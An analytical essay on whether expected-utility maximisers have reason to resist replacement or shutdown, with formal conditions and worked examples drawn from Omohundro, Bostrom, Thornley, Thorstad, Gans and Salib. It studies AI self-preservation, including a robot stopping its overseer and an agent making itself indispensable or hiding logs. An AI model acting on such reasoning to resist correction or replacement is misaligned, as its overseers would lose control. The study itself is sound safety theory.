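# Does Maximising Expected Utility Force an Agent to Avoid Being Replaced?

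## The claim and the calculation behind it

According to a well-known argument in the theory of rational action, an agent that maximises expected utility will try to lower its chance of being replaced, because a replaced agent loses the resources it needs for its goal. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, but most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form in that field, usually as a claim about survival in general. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, repeats the claim that continuing to operate is useful for almost any objective.

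Applied to replacement, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility.
2. Resources such as money, computing power and access help it to reach its goal.
3. Replacement takes those resources away from it.
4. Therefore the agent acts to make replacement less likely.

The steps sound natural, but they leave out how well the goal would be achieved once the agent is gone, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

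### The terms

Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference and nothing more. It need not stand for pleasure or self-interest, so a parent who would sooner die than let a child die can still maximise expected utility.

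The encyclopedia's worked example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Likewise, an agent's preference for not being replaced does not settle what it will do, because staying may require giving up something else it values, and then the strength of the preference matters.

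A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. The argument treats keeping one's role as an instrumental goal. The more general thesis, which Bostrom named instrumental convergence, is that many agents with different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. An agent might also come to value its own continuation as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a learning system confuses reward with value. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid being replaced even if keeping its role didn't help it gain resources.

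Goals also differ in whether it matters who does the work. A self-referential goal concerns only what the agent itself does or receives, while an outcome goal concerns a result in the world, whoever brings it about. Bostrom's example of handloom weavers made obsolete by mechanised looms illustrates the difference. Someone who wanted only more cloth had every reason to welcome the looms, but a weaver who wanted to keep earning a living from his skill had good reason to oppose them.

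Replacement means that another agent takes over the first agent's role and resources. Being made redundant is a case of it, since the first agent loses its place because nobody needs it any longer. Two neighbouring events are easy to run together with replacement:

- Shutdown means that the agent stops operating, whether or not anything takes its place. The formal definition in *Human Control* (2023) is stricter and requires any subagents to have stopped too. An agent can lose its role and go on running somewhere else, in which case it has a successor but has not shut down. It can also shut down and leave the role empty.
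- In a change of goal, the agent keeps its role and its resources but pursues something different from then on. Bostrom treats the reason to prevent this separately from the reason to survive.

The literature sometimes treats alteration and shutdown together. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for agents that would tolerate attempts to "alter or turn them off". The distinction matters a good deal here. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". This is a good argument about shutdown if nobody else is going to fetch the coffee, but it gives a robot much less reason to object if a second robot is already on its way to fetch it.

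### When resisting pays

Call the agent now in the role the incumbent, and the agent that would take it over the successor. Let r be the probability of replacement. Let V_stay be the expected utility if the incumbent keeps its role, and V_rep the expected utility if the successor takes over. The incumbent's present goal sets the scale for both. Its overall expected utility is then

(1 − r)·V_stay + r·V_rep

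Suppose the incumbent can do something that lowers r by an amount d, at a cost c in the same units. Its expected utility becomes

(1 − r + d)·V_stay + (r − d)·V_rep − c

Subtracting the earlier expression from this one leaves d·(V_stay − V_rep) − c. So lowering the chance of replacement pays only if

**d·(V_stay − V_rep) > c**

The original risk r has dropped out, so an incumbent that faces replacement with probability 0.9 gains as much from a reduction of 0.2 as one that faces it with probability 0.3. The level of r matters only because d cannot exceed it. If V_rep is higher than V_stay, the left side is negative, so the incumbent should not resist even when resisting requires no sacrifice, and it would do better to help the successor replace it.

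A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out and criticises, has the same structure. Thornley considers an agent with a shutdown button that someone will press with probability g if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower that probability to f or raise it to h. From six assumptions that don't amount to full expected-utility maximisation, Thornley shows that an agent will reliably act to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the act itself. That roughly corresponds to setting c at zero in the condition above, with d equal to g − f. The theorem concerns shutdown, but the reasoning also applies to replacement if "pressed"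 means that a successor takes the role.

The condition does not refer directly to the incumbent's resources, though they do affect V_stay, since an incumbent with more money and machines can usually achieve more. V_rep measures how well things turn out, by the incumbent's goal, when someone else holds the money and machines. If the successor uses them well, V_rep can be as high as V_stay or higher. "The agent loses its resources" therefore does not by itself imply V_stay > V_rep, and the four-step argument needs a further premise to reach its conclusion.

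V_stay and V_rep have to cover all of the agent's final goals. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several, including respect for what people want, and that what serves one goal may not serve the whole set. If the incumbent cares about the wishes of the people who ordered its replacement, defying them lowers V_stay.

The other is the cost, c. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, V_stay > V_rep is a claim about what would be valuable to have, and d·(V_stay − V_rep) > c is a claim about what it is rational to do. Arguments for the general thesis often establish something like the first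 claim and then assert the second.

### A worked example

For example, an agent schedules deliveries for a parcel company, and its utility is the number of parcels that arrive on time over the next 100 days. It expects 100,000 on-time parcels if it stays. The probability that the company will replace it before the first day is 0.4. The agent can cut that to 0.1 by resisting, so d, the reduction in probability, is 0.3. We assume for now that resisting does not itself make any parcels late.

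Whether the agent should resist depends on the successor and on which parcels count.

| Case | V_rep | Expected parcels if it does nothing | Expected parcels if it resists | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor has the same goal and is better at the job | 110,000 | 104,000 | 101,000 | −3,000 |
| Successor has another goal | 20,000 | 68,000 | 92,000 | +24,000 |
| Agent counts only parcels it delivers itself | 0 | 60,000 | 90,000 | +30,000 |

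In every row the agent loses the same resources with the same probability, but the gain ranges from −3,000 to +30,000 parcels. In the last row the successor's quality makes no difference, because only the agent's own deliveries count toward a self-referential goal.

If resisting sacrifices the equivalent of 3,000 parcels, V_stay must exceed V_rep by more than 3,000 / 0.3 = 10,000 parcels for resisting to have the higher expected utility. That loss can reverse the choice when the gap is narrow, but matters less when it is wide. The agent facing a successor with another goal still gains an expected 21,000 parcels by resisting.

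The agent may also not know which successor it will get. Suppose it gives probability p to the better scheduler with the same goal and 1 − p to the one with another goal. Then V_rep is 110,000p + 20,000(1 − p), which falls below 100,000 once p is less than 8/9. If resisting loses no parcels, it is therefore worthwhile once the probability of a successor with another goal is just over one in nine. If resisting loses 3,000 parcels, that probability must be more than two in nine. The threshold is low because the bad successor would lose 80,000 parcels, while the good one would add only 10,000. This uncertainty is probably the best reason to take the general claim seriously even for outcome goals, though the numbers are invented, and a successor only slightly worse than the incumbent would give a very different threshold.

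### What "forces" assumes

Saying that expected-utility maximisation *forces* an agent to avoid replacement takes several things for granted.

The argument requires the successor to do worse by the incumbent's goal, and the parcel table shows that it may not. The two can also do equally well if the goal is satiable, meaning that the agent can meet it in full and gains nothing from further resources. If our scheduler wanted only that 90,000 parcels be delivered, it would have no reason to prefer itself to a successor equally certain to reach 90,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar exceptions to the general argument for continued operation: the task may be complete, or another system may take over.

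The agent must be able to resist without too much effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a system that prefers to continue will resist only if it has available actions that affect the interruption and a policy that uses them. Some actions may backfire. A scheduler that hides its error logs to look indispensable might give the company a new reason to remove it. In that case d is negative, and the attempt makes things worse even if it takes no effort.

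The incumbent has to estimate r, how far it can move r, and what the successor would do over the incumbent's planning horizon, which is how far into the future an agent counts consequences when it chooses. Many models also use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which value is multiplied for each step of delay. With a daily factor of 0.9, a parcel delivered ten days from now counts for about 0.35 of a parcel delivered today. A short horizon or a low discount factor shrinks the gap between V_stay and V_rep, while the losses from resisting usually come immediately.

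Lastly, the agent must maximise expected utility over futures of different lengths. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks a future in which the agent operates for 100 days above or below one in which it stops after a day, or rates the two exactly equal. Some theorists question whether an agent must have preferences of this kind. Thorstad discusses Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), building on Thornley's work. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a longer and a shorter run of its own operation, though it can still prefer one 100-day run to another. When replacement would shorten its run, there is therefore no gap between V_stay and V_rep to put into the condition.

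### Four views of the claim

People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about how often the condition holds. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and keep its resources, which would ordinarily include a reason to avoid replacement. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) argues that the answer depends on the successor, since an AI would welcome a better AI that advanced its own goal but would have reason to fear a stronger one with different interests. Gallow and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argue that general arguments like Omohundro's and Bostrom's show at most a weak tendency and are little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Thornley and others who work with POST hold that an agent can rationally accept replacement, provided it does not rank longer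 runs of its own operation against shorter ones.

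## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to avoid replacement

Omohundro meant his argument to cover sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, whatever their goals. He also gave a reason to expect such systems to maximise expected utility. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person can travel in circles, using up time and energy, without ending up better off by their own standards. Other agents can profit from this kind of weakness, so a system able to inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove it if doing so takes few enough resources. By a standard theorem of economics, an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

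Bostrom is more cautious. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Even if nobody gives it a fear of death, it will act to prevent being turned off, because it would play no more games and its utility function assigns that future a very low value. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a robot which expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop him permanently, since its utility function covers only chess and includes no penalty for murder. The robot also has a reason to acquire computing power and money and to prevent their loss, because it needs computing power to run its programs and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors.

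Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the case for self-protection to one conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then the agent should try to stay on. The argument depends heavily on the clause about playing none. The chess robot counts only its own games, so V_rep is zero however good its successor is, as it was for the scheduler that counted only the parcels it delivered itself. A robot that wanted as much good chess in the world as possible would need another reason to prefer itself to a successor.

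Omohundro notes that a system can protect its goal by making copies of itself or building other agents that promote the same goal, which makes the loss of any one copy matter less. He thinks each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The same doubt applies to a successor that appears to share the incumbent's goal, and it lowers V_rep even when the successor is probably sincere. But a successor's greater ability may outweigh this doubt. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists this as an exception, saying that the less capable of two AIs with the same goals might destroy itself to let the stronger take control.

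Omohundro also qualified the claim from the start by defining the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He proposed to counteract them by building systems with cooperative goals and by creating laws for those systems and ways to enforce them. He doubted that barriers, such as denying a system access to its own code, would work, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. His claim is therefore about what follows from a simple goal when designers add nothing to it. An expected-utility maximiser that accepts replacement because its utility function gives enough weight to doing so is not a counterexample.

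### Agents that do not care whether they survive

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might restrain. We don't say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps them achieve many of their goals. His own thesis, instrumental convergence, is about what agents have reason to do.

Bostrom applies this to survival. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely if it is still around, which gives it a reason to survive. People tend to value survival for its own sake as well, but a designer could build an agent that does not. He holds that in many circumstances even this agent would care "to some degree" about surviving, as a means to its goals. The qualification matters because other reasons can outweigh this one.

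Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, makes the same point with Stuart Russell's line that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even with such a small task and no interest in its own existence, the robot has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the coffee. The chess robot's reason doesn't end in this way, because there is always another game to play.

Bostrom regards keeping final goals unchanged as in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so the continuation of one particular program or body need not matter much to its goal. He suggests that for such agents, continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival is. By that standard, an agent loses little when a successor with the same goals replaces it, but a great deal when it keeps its role and somebody rewrites its goals. Omohundro similarly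 expects a system facing destruction to accept new goals if they preserve some of its old ones.

Bostrom's boldest claim is that, with mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy to further almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan better for that region and defend it. He extends the point to goals that look easy to complete. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it can keep using resources to check. Each check is worth less than the last, but still worth something if the agent has no better use for the resources.

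Residual uncertainty can create a small gap between V_stay and V_rep even for satiable goals, which seemed to leave none. Suppose the agent puts the probability of 32 good paperclips at 0.9999 if it stays and 0.999 if a successor takes over, and that success is worth 1. The gap is then 0.0009, and cutting the chance of replacement by 0.3 is worth 0.00027. An agent that would lose nothing by resisting should resist, but almost any loss would outweigh the gain. Bostrom restricts the paperclip example to an agent that gives up nothing relevant by acting. He also notes that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do it, or that compete with others of similar power.

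### A model of the resource step

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the claim about resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into n regions, each with a state at each time step. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it allocates there. Each action leaves it with some set of resources from that region, which may be smaller or larger than what it put in. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter, and regions affect one another only through this shared pool. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions:

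U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It picks the feasible sequence of actions and allocations that makes this sum as high as possible.

Now suppose that the agent is indifferent to region i, which means that Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region ends in. One might expect it to leave the region alone. Let u be the most it can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i if

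- the agent can extract them without using up the resources that it puts in,
- doing so doesn't require resources that its plans for the other regions need, and
- the extracted resources make possible a plan for the other regions that is worth more than u.

They call extraction that returns at least the resources it uses a "cheap lunch". Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later generate at least that much. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens to region i, and can achieve at most u elsewhere if it extracts nothing from that region. The extracting strategy achieves more than u elsewhere, and its effects on region i don't change the total, so extracting nothing cannot be optimal. If the agent cares about region i a little, so that the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δu, it will still extract something provided that the plan this makes possible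 is worth more than u + Δu.

The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, while spending a unit of energy turns a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in region h, to which it is indifferent. Suppose h and one other region have four bits each, and the other region starts with four 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it can get a utility of at most 2, by burning two bits of the other region to turn the remaining two into 1s. If it burns all four bits of h, it can turn all four 0s into 1s, for a utility of 4. An agent that placed some value on leaving h intact would still burn part of it if that value was below 2.

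The result assumes that extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they can never hurt, and that the agent knows its universe well enough to find the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no practical algorithm could find it in a realistic environment. The result also assumes that extracting resources yields more than it uses up. They argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would not be enough to make a powerful AI leave people alone, as some suggest, because it would still take the resources here unless doing so used up more than it yielded. For the same reason, it would trade with people only while trade brought it more than force would.

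For the question of replacement, a more serious limitation is that the model has only one agent making choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it can represent self-preservation "only crudely", for instance by a rule that the agent loses all useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. Other agents can appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. The theorem thus compares resources that the agent uses with resources that it leaves alone, whereas in a replacement the successor can use them. If the successor would also turn all four 0s into 1s, the incumbent loses its energy supply but no utility. The model gives good support to the claim that resources help an agent reach its goal, but it doesn't show that the goal will suffer when those resources pass to another agent.

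### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button works directly from preferences and doesn't involve resources. As before, someone will press the button with probability g if the agent doesn't interfere, and the agent can lower that probability to f or raise it to h. Pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

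A lottery, in this setting, is a range of possible futures with a probability attached to each. Thornley assumes six things about the agent, which in plain words are:

1. Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get after each action, and judges the action by that prediction.
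3. It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button. If two futures differ only in that respect, it is indifferent between them.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance of X.

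In the proof, let On be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and Off the lottery it expects if somebody does. Trying to prevent the pressing gives Off with probability f and On with probability 1 − f, while leaving the button alone gives Off with a higher probability, g. Trying to prevent the pressing therefore shifts probability from Off to On, and by the sixth assumption an agent that prefers On to Off will prefer that shift. The proof also needs the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered, because a future that begins with interference is, strictly, a different future from one that begins without it. So an agent that prefers On will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and by the same reasoning an agent that prefers Off will reliably try to bring it about.

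An expected-utility maximiser satisfies the assumption about better chances automatically. If On has expected utility V_stay and Off has V_rep, the expected utility of prevention exceeds that of leaving the button alone by (g − f)·(V_stay − V_rep). This is the earlier condition for resisting, with the cost set to zero. But Thornley's agent needn't attach numbers to futures. It only has to prefer one of these two lotteries to the other, and it may be unable to rank many other pairs, so the conclusion covers more agents than expected-utility theory does. Thorstad notes that some authors reject several of the assumptions, including those about looking ahead and about consistent rankings, but he does not base his own criticism on that.

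The theorem is no more an argument for resistance than for surrender, since nothing in the six assumptions settles which lottery an agent prefers.

Thornley argues that a useful agent will often prefer a short run of operation to a long one, or the reverse. He considers an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length. If each run can yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are six short runs and six long ones, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. He then assumes completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4. It must then prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30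 of the 36 pairs. This makes it likely that the agent cares whether someone presses the button, though again we can't tell which outcome it would prefer. POST gives up the completeness assumption.

Thornley also considers that interfering takes time and energy the agent could spend on its goal. His result assumes an agent that is at least minimally patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less utility now for more later. Suppose it prefers a run worth 5 now and 9 later to one worth 6 now and 6 later, and prefers 6 now and 6 later to 6 now followed by shutdown. It must then prefer 5 now and 9 later to 6 now followed by shutdown, so it will give up a unit of utility today to remain in operation tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. An agent that prefers to be shut down will also give up utility to bring the shutdown about. Thornley concludes that patience, which makes an agent more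 useful, also makes it harder to keep under control. The theorem establishes that there are cases where the agent would give up utility to prevent or cause shutdown, but not that it would give up much in a typical case, which depends on what it stands to gain later.

### What a request changes

Thorstad accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but objects that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. The dog's preferences when nobody has spoken are a poor guide to what it will do once someone has. He therefore adds an earlier step to the model, where a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

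The shutdown request may change what the agent believes, because people wanting to stop it is evidence that carrying on could end very badly. Suppose the agent values continued operation at 100 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and values being shut down at 60. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, continuing has an expected utility of 89, so it prefers to stay on. If the request raises that chance to 5%, the expected utility of continuing falls to 45, so it prefers to shut down. All six of Thornley's assumptions can still hold in this case, but they now imply that the agent will press the button itself.

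Thorstad's other objection is that an agent may care whether it obeys. It might be indifferent to interfering with a button that nobody has mentioned, but object to interfering after someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates the assumption that interference doesn't matter in itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Both objections depend on what the agent values, so a defender of the argument has a possible reply. If somebody tells the chess robot that it is injuring bystanders, it learns nothing that lowers its expected number of games, because injuries do not enter its utility function. Thorstad allows that a defender could reply this way by assuming that agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them even when people state them emphatically, but he insists that the defender would have to argue for that assumption.

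Thornley offers part of such an argument. He doubts that anyone could become confident that a trained aversion to interfering with a button was general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances, because developers cannot yet predict or explain the behaviour of trained systems well and interference is a complicated concept. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent may fall short of what people want without having that disposition. Neither position follows from the theorem, and deciding between them would require knowing what goals training produces.

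Thorstad is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. His point about beliefs is weaker for ordinary replacement. If a company announces that it is swapping its scheduler for a cheaper one, this suggests that the company thinks well of the successor, but it doesn't warn the old scheduler of a disaster. The company's good opinion raises V_rep only if the company judges schedulers by something close to the incumbent's own goal. Thorstad's point about obedience applies better, because an agent that cares about complying with requests has a reason to step aside even when staying would do no harm.

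### An incentive and not a prediction

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint by a single author, defends the tradition in a narrower form. Clark starts from the power that people have to override an agent's goal. While they hold that power they may revoke the goal or stop the agent, and this lowers how far the agent can expect to achieve it. Anything that makes an override less likely is therefore valuable to the agent, other things being equal, provided that

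- the agent treats its goal as settled,
- success doesn't itself depend on the welfare of the people who hold the power, and
- the agent sees no value in their corrections.

Clark relies on stronger premises than Thornley, including that the agent has complete preferences and maximises expected utility, and accepts that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences. Clark adds that an agent uncertain about what its objective should be can instead have an incentive to accept replacement.

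This incentive does not imply any particular act of resistance. The agent might remove the people who can override it, comply with them, influence their decisions or make itself indispensable, and Clark holds that its choice will depend on the drawbacks of each. Making itself indispensable bears most directly on replacement, since people have less reason to replace an agent they cannot do without. If the drawbacks of every available action outweigh its benefits, the agent has what Clark calls "a regret" and does nothing about it. Bostrom similarly thought one could predict that a superintelligent agent would pursue certain instrumental goals, but not the specific actions it would take to pursue them.

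In a reply to Gallow, Clark concedes that an argument which gives the direction of an effect but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". A single preprint carries little authority, but this concession does not depend on the preprint's formalism. It also follows from the condition d·(V_stay − V_rep) > c. Even if staying is better, the condition holds only when the gap in value (V_stay − V_rep), multiplied by the amount by which the agent can reduce the risk (d), exceeds what the agent loses by trying (c).

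## The view that it depends on what the successor will do

An agent with an outcome goal wants a certain result and doesn't mind who brings it about. It cares about losing its role and resources only because of what the successor will do with them. If the successor has the same goal and more ability, the incumbent should want the handover to go ahead, and should help if helping takes little effort. If the successor will use the same money and machines for something else, the incumbent has the reason to resist that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Gans and, more recently, the legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, apply this reasoning to an AI that could build something stronger than itself, and both conclude that it would often decline to do so.

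### When an exact copy is a rival

Suppose the parcel company replaces its scheduler with an exact copy on another machine. If the scheduler wants parcels to arrive on time, it gains nothing by resisting, because the copy will deliver just as many on time. If the scheduler counts only its own deliveries, the copy is as bad for it as any other successor. The copy's goal matches the original's word for word, but "parcels that I deliver" now refers to the copy's deliveries.

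Salib gives a similar case. A paperclip-making AI builds a more capable AI and gives it a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. Suppose each AI pursues what its function rewards. If the function rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor for the same steel. If the function rewards both for every paperclip anyone makes, they have the same goal and are not rivals.

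Salib expects training to usually produce self-referential goals. Rewarding a system whenever anybody in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little about making paperclips, so developers reward a system for what it does itself, and its goals will tend to follow the rewards. The claim about what developers reward is convincing, but the claim about the resulting goals is less so. If the system is the only maker of paperclips in its training environment, "more paperclips" and "more paperclips made by me" earn exactly the same reward, so the rewards don't favour the second goal. Salib's argument therefore doesn't settle which goal the system will acquire, and this makes a great difference to how it should treat a successor.

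### How sure the incumbent has to be

An incumbent with an outcome goal will often be unsure what its successor wants. Let p be the probability that the successor shares its goal. In the parcel example, where the incumbent would deliver 100,000 parcels, a good successor 110,000 and a bad one 20,000, the incumbent should welcome replacement only if p exceeds 80/90, or about 0.89. More generally, let G be what the incumbent's goal gains from a good successor, and L what it loses to a bad one. Replacement is welcome only if

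**p > L / (L + G)**

The threshold would fall to a half if either the good successor delivered 180,000 parcels or the bad successor delivered 90,000. If the good successor is only as good as the incumbent, G is zero and the threshold is 1. The incumbent then never prefers to be replaced, and it prefers to stay if there is any chance that the successor is bad.

For some values of p, the incumbent neither welcomes a successor nor resists one. If resisting loses 3,000 parcels and cuts the risk by 0.3, as before, these values run from about 0.78 to 0.89. An incumbent that puts p at 0.85 would rather stay, but not enough to resist.

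Uncertainty also gives the incumbent a reason to inspect its successor. Suppose p is 0.8, so that V_rep is 92,000. If the scheduler could find out with certainty whether its successor is good or bad, and block only a bad one, it would expect 0.8 × 110,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 108,000 parcels, compared with 100,000 if it blocked every successor. It should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 8,000 parcels for the inspection. A scheduler that counts only its own deliveries would sacrifice none, because nothing it could learn about the successor's goal would change its decision.

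### Gans's contest for resources

Gans considers a successor that the incumbent would have to switch on. He published the model as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2018, and a version appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. The working paper addresses the "paperclip apocalypse", in which a superintelligent AI takes all available resources to make paperclips.

The model starts from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle economy", in which agents take things from one another instead of trading. A stronger agent can seize everything a weaker one holds, seizing uses up no resources, and weak agents cannot band together. Each person has some resources and a strength from 0 to 1. If an AI is stronger than all of them and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

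But a newly built paperclip AI has no special ability to seize things, so Gans gives it a strength of 0 and lets it spend resources on becoming stronger. Reaching strength y takes c(y) in resources, and allows the AI to seize whatever people weaker than y hold. It chooses y to make the most paperclips from what remains:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Here f(s) is the amount held by the person with strength s. In the model so far, if each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, the AI keeps getting stronger until nobody is stronger than it is, and it takes everything, which is the paperclip apocalypse.

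Gans then asks how the AI would become stronger. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with more specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. He defends the first assumption by analogy with the division of labour, which Babbage extended to mental work in the 1830s. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI cannot choose a higher y directly and has to switch on a second AI whose goal is power.

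The second AI will soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, whose strength is 0, and it can use any amount of resources to become stronger still. So it takes everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. Requiring the second AI to hand over any resources it doesn't need for gaining power would make no difference, because it needs them all. The paperclip AI foresees that it will make no paperclips if it switches the second AI on and some if it doesn't, so it leaves the second AI off.

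Gans calls the general difficulty a control problem and gives three conditions for it:

1. The new agent's interests differ from those of the agent that switches it on.
2. The new agent wants more resources than the first agent, and everyone no stronger than the first agent, hold between them.
3. The new agent is stronger than the first.

When all three conditions hold, a person or AI that switches on the new agent loses everything to it. So if people cannot control a paperclip AI that gains power, the paperclip AI cannot control a power-seeking AI either. The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI to find better ways of making paperclips, because the research AI doesn't gain strength and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it.

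In the earlier notation, V_stay is positive and V_rep is zero, and c is also zero because the incumbent only has to leave a switch alone. Gans concludes that a paperclip AI in this position would have to get its resources by trade, which could not leave people worse off. The conclusion doesn't cover an AI whose original goal was power. Gans ends *AI and the paperclip problem*, his plain-language account of the argument for VoxEU, by warning that the greater risk is a person who builds an AI to acquire power and succeeds.

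One objection is that the paperclip AI might be able to align the AI it builds by giving the new AI a goal that serves its own. It could tell the new AI to fetch resources for making paperclips, and the first of the three conditions would then fail. Salib regards both the assumption that it can't do this and the assumption about specialised AIs as highly debatable.

Gans anticipated the objection that an AI built to gather resources for the paperclip AI ought to stop once it has gathered enough. Because the resource-gathering AI cannot be certain that nobody will need it again, and could not switch itself back on, it keeps running and gaining power, using resources that the paperclip AI would have turned into paperclips.

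This shows that the two AIs would disagree about something, but the result requires more than disagreement. If the helper held back a twentieth of what it seized as a precaution and passed on the rest, the paperclip AI would still end up with far more paperclips than it could make alone, so it should switch the helper on. It should refrain only if it expects the helper's precautions to use up nearly everything the helper seizes, and the reply doesn't show that they would.

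The assumption about specialised AIs may matter even more. A single AI that could learn to gain power while holding itself to its original goal would not have to trust any other agent. Gans accepts that the paperclip apocalypse would then still follow. He says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible, and suggests that AI researchers and philosophers study the question.

### Why an AI might not trust what it builds

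Salib tries to avoid both of these assumptions. His argument applies both to an AI that trains a separate successor and to one that retrains itself, because it depends on what the later system will pursue. He writes about an AI's reasons and fears, but notes that readers may take these words as metaphors for how a system pursuing an objective would act.

His main reason for thinking that a successor's goal would differ is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. He cites an experiment in which an AI in a virtual environment was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened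 the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Salib applies this to succession with the example of an AI that was rewarded for making paperclips and came to value bending metal into the shape of paperclips. It trains a more capable system using the same code for the objective function. The new system discovers that casting is more efficient than bending, receives large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. The new system does better on the objective function, but it is a disaster for the first AI's goal because it will use the metal for casting.

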